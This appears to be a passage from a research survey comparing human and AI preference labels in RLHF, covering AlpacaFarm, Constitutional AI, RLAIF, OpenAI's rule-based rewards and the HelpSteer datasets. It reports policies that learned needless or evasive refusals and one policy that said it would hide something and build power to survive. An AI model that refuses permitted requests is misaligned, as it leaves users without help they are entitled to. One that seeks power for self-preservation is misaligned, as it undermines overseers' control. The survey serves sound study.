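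The curves also had different evaluators. People judged the policies trained on human labels, while the GPT-4 prompt judged the policies trained on its own labels. The lack of a decline in the GPT-4 curve therefore shows only that GPT-4 kept preferring what its labels had rewarded. The published curves don't show whether people would have started to dislike those responses much earlier.

Overoptimization can be limited even when labels are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models reduced overoptimization even when 25% or 35% of the labels were wrong. In *AlpacaFarm*, stopping PPO early was enough for training on human labels to produce the best policy.

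### Why human labels won here

The simplest possibility is that this result and the tie in the Google study reflect the same modest advantage for human labels. The GPT-4 policy tied with Davinci003, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the human-label policy would beat the GPT-4 policy about 55% of the time. The researchers did not run that comparison. The Google study found an even split on summaries, a difference of five points. If the Google result rested on about 500 judgments, the 95% margin on that difference is about 6.6 points, so chance alone could explain it. A true advantage of two or three points for human labels would fit both studies.

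If the difference is real, the task is an obvious possible explanation. Human labels may carry more information when instructions range from history questions to rap lyrics than when every prompt asks for a short summary. *AlpacaFarm* can't test this, because its policies all trained on the same mixture. Its test set includes 129 instructions from Anthropic's collection of helpful dialogue, the source of the Google study's dialogue data, but with so few instructions, the standard error of the difference between two policies would be about six points.

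The choice of AI labeler clearly matters. Replacing the GPT-4 prompt with the noisy pool lowered the win rate by seven points, with the same task, evaluators and starting model. That drop is larger than the gap between human and GPT-4 labels, and less likely to be due to chance. It doesn't show that PaLM 2 L, the labeler in the Google study, was better than GPT-4. But the Google researchers got more information from each pair, because their labels were graded and averaged over both orders, while the GPT-4 prompt gave a single choice from one random order.

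*AlpacaEval* says that the 16 crowdworkers who passed the qualification test supplied the training labels and also made the human evaluations. This overlap may have favored human labels, because a policy trained on these workers' choices could learn preferences particular to the group, and the same people would then rate it higher for them. In the Google study, the people who judged the results had not supplied the human labels.

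Matched raters could also explain why GPT-4's labels did worse even though individual crowdworkers and the GPT-4 prompt both agreed with the human majority on about 66% of pairs. Much of the disagreement among crowdworkers was inconsistency, which a reward model can partly average out over thousands of labels. GPT-4 was more consistent, so more of its disagreement came from stable preferences that differed from the crowdworkers', and a reward model would learn those.

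However, the researchers dropped a crowdworker whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time, which made the remaining human labels slightly more like GPT-4's. New raters could directly test the effect of matching by judging the saved responses again, which would cost $242 per policy at the original price.

Response length strongly influenced the crowdworkers' preferences. According to *AlpacaEval*, a rule that always picks the longer response agrees with the human majority on 62% of pairs, only about four points below an individual crowdworker. After 40 steps of PPO on human labels, responses averaged 683 characters, up from 278 for the SFT model. Crowdworkers even gave the small policy trained on human labels a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55% against 53%, after the researchers told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.

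Even so, length can't explain all the differences between the policies. The noisy-pool policy also wrote long responses, averaging 638 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80, yet at step 40 it did no better than SFT. Length could still account for some of the gap between human and GPT-4 labels. When one response was clearly longer, crowdworkers chose it 64% of the time and the prompted GPT-4 chose it 60%.

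### The same labels on a stronger model

Ivison and colleagues later used the public AlpacaFarm labels to train a stronger SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, with DPO. On instruction-following tests, the policy trained on GPT-4's labels scored 46.3 and the one trained on human labels scored 44.5, compared with 44.2 before preference training. This reverses the original order, but the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs, and a GPT-4 model judged two of the three tests that make up the score.

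Neither set of labels improved the stronger model much overall. Its average score across all the abilities tested, including reasoning, coding and safety, was 56.9 with GPT-4's labels and 56.2 with human labels, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. The labeled responses came from a much weaker model, so training on preferences between them may have added little to what Tülu 2 could already do.

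## Which labels train a more harmless model?

Two early studies found that AI labels trained a more harmless policy than human labels did. The first, *Constitutional AI*, is weak evidence that the source of the labels made the difference, because it changed so much else. Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test and still found a clear advantage for AI labels, though they didn't check whether the policy had become safer by dodging questions. In a later OpenAI study, by contrast, human labels trained the safest policy, but that policy also refused far more requests that it should have answered.

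### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. People still judged helpfulness, but for harmlessness they contributed only a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples for the prompts.

The first stage, which is supervised, begins with an assistant that the team had trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone, so it often goes along with harmful requests. The researchers give it a red-team prompt, written to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then ask the assistant to critique its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask for a revision without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against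 the hacking and mentions the legal risk.

The assistant critiqued and revised its response to each prompt four times, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. Some principles covered harm in general, and others targeted particular kinds. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and a language model had written the rest. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

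The second stage uses AI labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each red-team prompt. A separate language model is given the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing responses, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities this second model assigns to A and B are used as a graded label, as in the Google study.

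This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each prompt. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning.

In a variant of the method, the labeler reasons step by step before it chooses. It usually picks one option in its written reasoning, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these confident labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. With this limit, a label corresponded to only a small gap in reward between the two responses, even when the labeler strongly favored one.

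### The crowdworkers' comparison

For comparison, the team trained policies with RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness labels came from earlier red-teaming, in which crowdworkers tried to elicit harmful output from a model and compared its responses.

A new group of crowdworkers then talked with the finished policies, choosing between two policies' responses at each turn. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, covering 24 saved versions of the policies. The largest policy had 52 billion parameters.

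The policies trained on AI labels had clearly higher harmlessness Elo scores than those trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. The variant with step-by-step reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the basic one. Bai and colleagues plot the scores but don't state the differences in numbers.

### How much of the lead came from the labels?

Only the policies trained with AI labels started from a model trained on revised answers. That difference can't explain the whole result, because the starting model was still less harmless than the final RLHF policy. It became more harmless than that policy only after reinforcement learning with AI labels.

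The head start may still have mattered a lot. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy writes, and the revised model already explained its refusals. The team could have separated the effect of the head start from that of the labels by training the revised model on human harmlessness labels, but they report no such policy.

A bigger problem is that the raters and the earlier labelers had different instructions. The team had asked the earlier labelers to pick the more harmless response, or in some of the work the more harmful one. "I can't answer that" is a harmless response, so their choices often rewarded evasion. The team told the new raters to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, so these raters marked down the evasiveness that the RLHF policy had learned from the earlier labels.

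A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in a share $e$ of comparisons both responses are harmless but the RLHF policy is evasive, and that raters always follow their instructions. If they split evenly on everything else, the AI-labeled policy's win rate is

$$e+\frac{1-e}{2}=\frac{1+e}{2}$$

The instructions alone would produce a lead of 100 Elo points, or a 64% win rate, if the RLHF policy gave evasive answers in 28% of the comparisons ($e=0.28$). This seems plausible, since Bai and colleagues describe their RLHF policies as often evasive on sensitive subjects and those trained on AI labels as "virtually never evasive".

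The RLHF policy's scores also suggest that penalizing evasive answers had a strong effect. Its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it had become more evasive. They also had a language model estimate, on a scale from 0 to 4, how far a red-teamer had succeeded in drawing out something harmful. This score doesn't penalize evasion, and by it the RLHF policy kept getting less harmful throughout training. So did the policies trained with AI labels, and the paper doesn't claim that they did better than the RLHF policy on this score.

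Evasion could therefore explain most, and possibly all, of the lead. The model trained on AI labels may still be the better product, because a refusal with reasons is more useful than one without. But Anthropic might have gotten a similar result by giving human labelers the new instructions.

The AI labels had other advantages. They probably far outnumbered the human harmlessness labels, and they were given to responses from the model that reinforcement learning started from. Unlike the human labels, they were also graded, and Bai and colleagues found that graded AI labels worked much better than AI labels rounded to a plain choice.

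### The same pairs with different labels

Lee and colleagues removed most of these differences. They repeated their dialogue experiment on more than 40,000 pairs from Anthropic's red-teaming data, again with human and AI labels for the same responses. Neither policy was trained with critique and revision.

The table gives the harmless rates from human raters.

| Policy | Harmless rate | Length-adjusted |
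|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64% | 64% |
| RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The RLAIF policy gave harmful responses 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the RLHF policy. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, which Lee and colleagues found statistically significant. They don't state how many responses the raters judged on this task, but even with only 150 per policy, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points, and the 12-point gap is well over twice that.

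This is the strongest evidence that AI labels can do better than human ones on harmlessness, but it doesn't identify the reason. PaLM 2 L may have recognized harm better than the crowdworkers did. Its labels were also graded and probably more consistent. Even with the best prompt, they agreed with the human labels on only about 72% of pairs.

### Can a policy score well by dodging?

A model can raise its harmless rate by being evasive, and the Google study reports neither a measure of evasion nor a helpfulness score for these policies. Lee and colleagues took their test prompts from the same red-teaming data, so the raters mostly saw attempts to provoke harm and had no set of ordinary requests on which to notice needless refusals.

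The labeling prompt is somewhat concerning because one of its examples presents an evasive answer as the better one. The prompt asks PaLM 2 L to pick the more harmful response and includes two worked examples. In the first, a user asks how to embezzle money. One response describes how to falsify accounts, and the other says "I'm afraid that's not how it works" and asks the user to explain. The example sensibly marks the first response as the harmful one, but neither example includes a clear refusal with reasons.

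Adjusting for length doesn't help settle the question. RLAIF's harmless rate would rise from 88% to an estimated 91% if its responses were as long as the SFT model's. The rise could equally mean that longer responses tended to be more harmful and RLAIF's were longer than average, or that shorter responses tended to be more harmful and RLAIF's were shorter.

Evasion has distorted this type of measure before. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained one policy on AI labels alone, without any helpfulness data, and it became evasive as training went on. It ranked as the most harmless of three policies on a score that rated each conversation separately, much like the one in the original Constitutional AI work. But over the same period, its harmlessness score from crowdworkers who were told to penalize evasion fell.

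The RLAIF policy in the Google study may have been rated more harmless than the RLHF policy partly because it was more evasive. But the human labels for those pairs also tended to reward evasion, so training encouraged it in both policies. Rating the saved responses again, this time for whether they engaged with the user's question, would probably settle this.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) does measure needless refusals. It compared human safety labels with a language model that grades responses against detailed rules.

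The researchers first wrote a policy document that assigns a type of response to each kind of request involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice or self-harm. Under this policy, the model should respond to a request for malware with a short apology and a refusal. If someone expresses a wish to harm themselves, it should respond with empathy and decline to give methods. It should respond normally to a request to classify or summarize hateful text.

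The researchers then broke the document into simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A large language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers found that models are more accurate when judging such narrow statements than when applying a long policy all at once.

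The total reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ adds these judgments to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on human helpfulness labels:

$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(x,y)$$

Here $f_i$ is a number based on the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. There are about 20 such numbers for each type of response. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of differing quality for each prompt, used the rules to rank them, and minimized

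$$\max\big(0,\;1+R(x,y_l)-R(x,y_w)\big)$$

over pairs in which $y_w$ ranks above $y_l$. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

In an invented example, a user asks for malware. The helpfulness reward model scores working code at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 0.5. The grader puts the probability of forbidden content at 0.95 for the code and 0.02 for the refusal, and this probability has a weight of $-3$. The totals are $-0.85$ for the code and $0.44$ for the refusal, so the refusal leads by about 1.3 points and the pair adds nothing to the loss.

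People still had a part in this. The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts, besides writing the rules.

The human-label policy used labels from annotators who had worked on similar safety prompts for several months. For each prompt, they sampled four responses, rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and supplied an ideal response. Combined with the same helpfulness data, these labels made up about 1% of the reward model's training data. A third policy used only the helpfulness data.

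Team members compared responses from the three policies without knowing which policy had written each one. Their set contained 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal and 283 that called for an answer. Automated graders also evaluated the policies on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

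| Policy | No unsafe content, human raters | No needless refusal, human raters | No unsafe content, WildChat | No needless refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The policy trained on human labels gave no unsafe responses in the human evaluation, but it refused about 15% of the requests that it should have answered, compared with 3% for the rule-based policy. Human labels would have looked better if the researchers had reported only the share of safe responses, as Lee and colleagues did.

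Mu and colleagues combine the two rates into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 97.1 for the rule-based policy and 91.7 for the human-label policy. This score oversimplifies the choice. The policy trained with no safety data scores 95.8, higher than the human-label policy. Few developers would agree with that ranking, because an unsafe answer can do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

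Which labels are better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal. In the human evaluation, the rule-based policy does 12.3 points better on needless refusals and 2.7 points worse on unsafe content, so human labels are better if a point of unsafe content matters more than about 4.5 times as much as a point of needless refusal. On WildChat and XSTest, the rule-based policy does 4.0 points better on needless refusals and 3.8 points worse on unsafe content, so human labels are better if unsafe content matters even slightly more.

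The study also changed more than the source of the labels. The rules were used directly as part of the reward, while the human labels were first used to train a reward model. The two policies learned from different example responses before reinforcement learning. The automated evaluations used the same kind of grader as the rule-based training, but Llama Guard 2, an independent safety classifier, gave the same ordering on WildChat. It classified 98.8% of responses as safe for the policy trained with human labels and 95.2% for the one trained with rules.

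### Why human safety labels were hard to get right

The researchers in the OpenAI study had already corrected their human labels once. The first policy trained on the original labels refused every safe request in the evaluation, which also gave it a perfect safety score. The researchers had asked annotators for diverse responses but had not said how many of the safe prompts should include a low-rated refusal, and only about a third did. Refusals therefore appeared as good responses about three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer.

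To fix this, the researchers inserted ready-made refusals as bad responses to all the safe prompts and trained again. The 84.7% in the table comes from this corrected policy.

This failure came from the unbalanced set of responses more than from the human labelers. An AI labeler judging the same set would probably have trained a reward model with the same flaw. The rule-based reward avoids the problem because it scores whatever the policy writes, including needless refusals of a kind missing from the data.

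Other problems did come from relying on people. When users mentioned self-harm, some annotators favored replies with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. The guidelines hadn't covered this, so the annotators used their own assumptions. The researchers checked samples of the labels every week, looked for gaps in the instructions, and sent clarifications.

Human labels are expensive to correct. If a company changes its mind about what counts as a good refusal, it may have to discard its old labels or collect them again. With rules, the researchers edit a prompt, and the change applies to every response at once. They still needed several rounds of editing to make the grader accurate, and they expect the method to work less well for qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as what makes a good essay.

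AI feedback and human feedback can be used together. When the researchers added the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety labels, needless refusals by a smaller policy fell by about 16 percentage points.

Whether rules can replace human labelers also depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Labelers may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI's annotators rated responses against a company policy, so they were mainly extending the designers' judgments, and an accurate grader can do the same job. But such a grader would be a poor substitute for a representative sample of people deciding what the policy should be.

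### How much depends on the written principle?

"AI feedback" can mean very different things because researchers write the principles the AI labeler applies. Kundu and colleagues tested the effect of the principles by changing them while keeping the labeler the same.

Researchers compared two sets of principles for addressing statements that ordinary harmlessness training may miss, such as a stated desire for power or survival. One set targeted five such traits directly. The other had nine variations on the idea that the AI should do what is best for humanity. The researchers applied both sets to the same questions and the same pairs of responses, so any difference between the resulting reward models came from the principles.

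The general principles did almost as well as the specific ones at detecting most of these traits. They did worst at detecting an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the reward model preferred the safer answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This makes sense, since that trait has no obvious connection to the good of humanity. The general principles worked well only for the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters.

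On ordinary harmfulness, a reward model trained with the general principles did better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers all agreed on which response was more harmless. This result compares directly with human labels, but only for reward models. The study did not include reinforcement learning with human harmlessness labels.

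"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" compared policies trained under different principles, all starting from the same partly trained assistant and using the same prompts. One policy learned from labels made with the original Constitutional AI principles, and another from labels about the good of humanity. Both also learned from human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers found the two about equally helpful and the second almost as harmless as the first, even though none of its labels dealt with ordinary harm.

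But the original principles left a gap. Both policies were asked what they would do if others wanted to take away something essential to their survival. The policy trained with the original principles suggested hiding it and "building up my own power", while the one trained with the general principles answered that it would not deceive or harm anyone to ensure its own survival. An AI labeler good at spotting toxic or illegal content may do little about a problem its principles don't mention.

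*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that when a principle is as broad as "good for humanity", the labeler fills in its meaning from its training data, which may favor some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to see before release. Kundu and colleagues raise a similar concern about leaving important moral questions to an opaque model. More specific principles make it easier to check what the labeler was supposed to reward, although someone still has to choose them.

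Some recent projects take their principles from public sources. *Statutory AI* (2026) uses existing laws in the critique and revision steps. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

### Tests on small open models

Constitutional AI also reduces harm in much smaller models, though with side effects. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B, first training the model on about 10,000 of its own revisions and then using DPO to train it on about 5,000 response pairs labeled by GPT-4o.

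The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, with most of the loss in the second turn. Zhang attributes the drop to refusals. Another possible cause is that training made the policy sometimes repeat polite closing lines over and over. It seems to have learned the repetition from the revisions, many of which ended in strings of emojis.

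The critique step can also fail outright. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested it with 90 harmful prompts on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after suppressing the models' tendency to refuse. They did no further training. The two Llama-based models removed much of the harm from their answers. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify any problem, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

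Suppressing refusals may have caused part of this. It cut Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 74% to 54%, close to chance. The same model still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. That is mildly encouraging for AI labeling, where the model also chooses between given options, but Chacón Menke and Tan did not test labeling.

Neither of these studies trained a policy on human labels, so they can't show whether human or automated labels are better. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares two automated sources, a rule-based labeler and an AI judge, on the same 443 pairs. Over five training runs, the policies refused 85.0% of toxic requests with the rule-based labels and 84.8% with the judge's. This is close to a tie, with a 95% interval for the difference of $-0.10$ to $0.59$ percentage points. However, the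 rule-based labeler had selected the pairs, and the result might have been different if the judge had selected them.

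## How do AI and human labels compare on newer datasets and specialist tasks?

In a large 2024 comparison, researchers trained the same model on 14 preference datasets, and AI-labeled data performed better than human-labeled data. NVIDIA has since collected human labels much more carefully, and reward models trained on them were more accurate than those trained on data labeled partly by AI. Both results come from comparing whole datasets, so the labels are only one of several possible explanations.

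### Fourteen datasets, one model

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a separate policy on each dataset, starting from Tülu 2 13B, the SFT model on which they also tried the AlpacaFarm labels. They tested each policy on 11 benchmarks, averaged the scores within each of six categories, and then averaged the category scores. The table gives the main results but leaves out factuality, which stayed within a point of the SFT model's 55.4 for every dataset.

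| Dataset | Labels from | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | n/a | n/a | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
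| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

In Chatbot Arena, volunteers ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dialogue data that several earlier experiments used.

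UltraFeedback beat the best human-labeled dataset by about three points on average and by more than seven on instruction following. The Arena volunteers' votes came close to UltraFeedback on instruction following, but training on them made the policies much less safe. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. The policy trained on the 2023 votes had a low average only because of its safety score. With the SFT model's safety score, it would have averaged 58.8, higher than any other policy trained on human labels.

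No dataset improved coding by more than 1.5 points. For mathematics, the researchers used PRM800k, which OpenAI built from human ratings of the steps in worked solutions. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't, so the pairs reflect correctness rather than preference. Training on these pairs raised the reasoning score from 47.8 to 49.7, a smaller gain than with UltraFeedback.

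### What differs besides the labels

Unlike the Google experiment, this comparison also changes the prompts and responses. The HH-RLHF responses came from Anthropic's early assistants, while the UltraFeedback responses came from 17 models ranging from Pythia 12B to GPT-4. When GPT-4 wrote the preferred response, DPO makes the policy more likely to write like GPT-4, whether a human or an AI chose that response.

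Ivison and colleagues partly tested this. They built three subsets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, each using only responses from the highest-scoring, middle or lowest-scoring models. The resulting policies averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so stronger responses gave no visible advantage. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the quality of the responses.

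The number of pairs also matters, but it can't explain why UltraFeedback beat HH-RLHF, which is more than twice as large. When the researchers cut HH-RLHF to 60,908 pairs, the same number as UltraFeedback, models trained on it averaged 57.8 with DPO and 57.9 with PPO, compared with 61.0 and 62.2 for UltraFeedback.

Dataset size may explain the whole gap for HelpSteer. Training on its 9,270 human-labeled pairs produced an average score of 58.0, while UltraFeedback subsets of about 10,000 pairs produced averages from 57.3 to 58.6. Each of those subsets used a single source of prompts or a single group of models, so a random sample of UltraFeedback would have been more varied and might have scored higher. Even so, the table is weak evidence that GPT-4's labels were better than HelpSteer's for the same number of pairs.

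The labels also differ in detail. For HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the labeler rated each response separately on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the researchers averaged those ratings to decide which response was better. The Arena and HH-RLHF labels only record a choice. UltraFeedback also contains a single overall score for each response. When the researchers used that score to pick the pairs instead, the average fell from 61.0 to 60.3. The loss is small, but the labeler, prompts and pool of responses were the same.

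### The comparison on eight newer models

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran a similar comparison with newer models. They trained eight open SFT models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with identical DPO settings and tested them on 14 benchmarks. UltraFeedback beat NVIDIA's human-labeled HelpSteer data for all eight models. On average, UltraFeedback raised the score by 1.9 points over SFT, while HelpSteer raised it by 0.5.

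Most of these benchmarks have fixed correct answers or tests that a program can run, so the result can't be due to a GPT-4 judge favoring GPT-4's labels. Results on individual tasks are less consistent. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on UltraFeedback raised the Llama 3.1 8B policy's score from 12.1 to 18.8, while HelpSteer raised it to 14.9. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, the Qwen 2.5 7B policy's score rose from 72.7 to 76.1 with one dataset and 76.3 with the other. The Llama policy followed precise instructions slightly better after training on HelpSteer than on UltraFeedback, but the Qwen policy followed them clearly worse.

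Djuhera and colleagues attribute the weak HelpSteer results to its small size and to pairs of nearly identical responses. They had an independent reward model score both responses in every pair, and the score differences for HelpSteer clustered near zero. A language model also rated 35% of the HelpSteer prompts as average or worse, compared with less than 25% for UltraFeedback. The labels in the two datasets looked similar, with the reward model agreeing with the recorded choice in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs in each.

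The choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of dataset. The researchers combined five datasets and kept mainly pairs with good prompts where the reward model also scored the preferred response higher. Training on this selection raised the Llama policy's average by 2.1 points over the best single dataset, more than twice the gap between UltraFeedback and HelpSteer on the same model. This gain could have occurred even if few of the labels were better, because dropping near-ties and vague prompts also helps.

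### More careful human labeling

NVIDIA's later datasets show how much human labels can improve. For the original HelpSteer, one annotator rated each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI. At least three people rated every response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed by more than two points on helpfulness. Scale AI dropped annotators who often disagreed with the others. Together, Scale AI and the researchers discarded about half of all the ratings.

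Agreement on helpfulness, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data. The team then trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model on several human-labeled datasets and tested it on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The model picked the better response 66.1% of the time after training on HelpSteer, 73.9% after HH-RLHF, 79.1% after Open Assistant (a dataset from volunteers) and 88.8% after HelpSteer2.

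Scores vary by almost 23 points among datasets that all count as human feedback. Better annotation can't explain all of this difference, because stronger and more varied models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses. AI-labeled data also did well on the same test. ArmoRM, a reward model built on the much smaller Llama 3 8B with GPT-4-generated data, scored 90.8%, though it differs in training method as well as labels.

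In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released the direct comparisons that annotators had made alongside their ratings of the same responses. For each pair, three to five annotators chose the response they preferred, said how much better it was, and explained why. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments and dropped the pair if those still differed widely or averaged out to a tie. This left 7,118 pairs.

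A reward model trained on both the ratings and the comparisons scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models at the time. It started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 84.0% when prompted to judge the pairs. GPT-4o scored 86.7%. Training on a modest set of human labels therefore made the model a much better judge than prompting alone did.

The closest competitor was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 93.8% and whose training data included GPT-4's labels. It led on the hard chat questions, 91.4% to 85.7%, but mostly on the three groups of questions that relied on GPT-4's judgments, where its lead was 10.8 to 19.2 points. On the three groups where humans set the correct answers, it led by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the two reward models were nearly equal on these questions if human judgment is the standard.

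The HelpSteer2-Preference results also suggest that Djuhera and colleagues may have underrated NVIDIA's labels, because they built their HelpSteer pairs from average ratings. Wang and colleagues had found that ratings converted into preferences trained comparatively weak Bradley-Terry reward models. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still had a consistent preference almost half the time.

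The training algorithm made an even larger difference. Wang and colleagues tested their policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 55.7 before this training. DPO on the human-labeled pairs lowered its score to about 53, while reinforcement learning with the human-trained reward model raised it to 85.0, above GPT-4o's 79.3. Both of the broad dataset comparisons relied mainly on DPO, so they may greatly understate how much human labels can improve a model. The same may be true of AI labels, but none of the policies in this experiment learned from AI labels alone.

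### Specialist annotators for science and code

NVIDIA left prompts containing code out of HelpSteer2 because its annotators had no particular expertise in programming. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited specialists for the next version, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators needed a relevant degree to label science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to label code, and fluency in the language to label any of 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labeled over 40,000 pairs.

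The researchers let annotators search the internet but banned LLM tools. The ban kept the labels human but may have made them less accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people who labeled without LLM tools had lower agreement rates than people working with LLMs, especially on tasks with checkable answers.

The NVIDIA team then trained a separate reward model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on each of several datasets. Two of these datasets, INF-ORM-Preference and Skywork-Preference, mix human and AI labels. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model scored the correct response higher. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors, and JudgeBench tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

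| Training data | Labels from | RM-Bench | RM-Bench math | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench safety | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | People, including specialists | 79.9 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | Fluent speakers | 82.4 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 93.8 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and AI | 76.3 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 94.8 | 66.9 |
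| Skywork-Preference | People and AI | 73.6 | 69.3 | 60.6 | 94.2 | 64.9 |

All three human-labeled sets had higher overall scores than the two mixed ones. The English parts of HelpSteer3 led INF-ORM by 12 points on mathematics and about 8 on code. The order reversed on safety, which isn't surprising, since NVIDIA had removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses.

This is the best evidence that careful human labels can beat AI-assisted ones on technical subjects, but it has clear limits. The prompts and responses differ between datasets, and both mixed datasets include human labels from HelpSteer2. NVIDIA also trained every reward model in the table, including those trained on its competitors' data.

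It's also unclear whether specialist knowledge caused the difference. A reward model trained only on the science and mathematics labels scored 79.9 on RM-Bench mathematics, and one trained only on general prompts, labeled without the extra requirements, scored 79.8. The specialists labeled only about a quarter as many pairs, which counts in their favor, but training on the labels in other languages produced a higher score than either.

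The code labels helped even less with coding. A model trained only on them scored 65.5 on RM-Bench code, below the 68.5 of a model trained only on the science labels. The researchers had asked the software engineers to consider comments and style as well as correctness, but both benchmarks measure only correctness. The engineers' preferences may be useful to working programmers in ways these benchmarks don't measure.

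For mathematics and competitive programming, developers often need neither human nor AI labels, because a program can check the final answer and provide the reward. AI feedback is spreading to subjects where answers are harder to check this way. According to Lambert, training with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model usually writes for each prompt, now meaningfully improves scientific reasoning and factuality. That shows AI feedback is useful in these subjects, but not how it compares with a specialist's labels.

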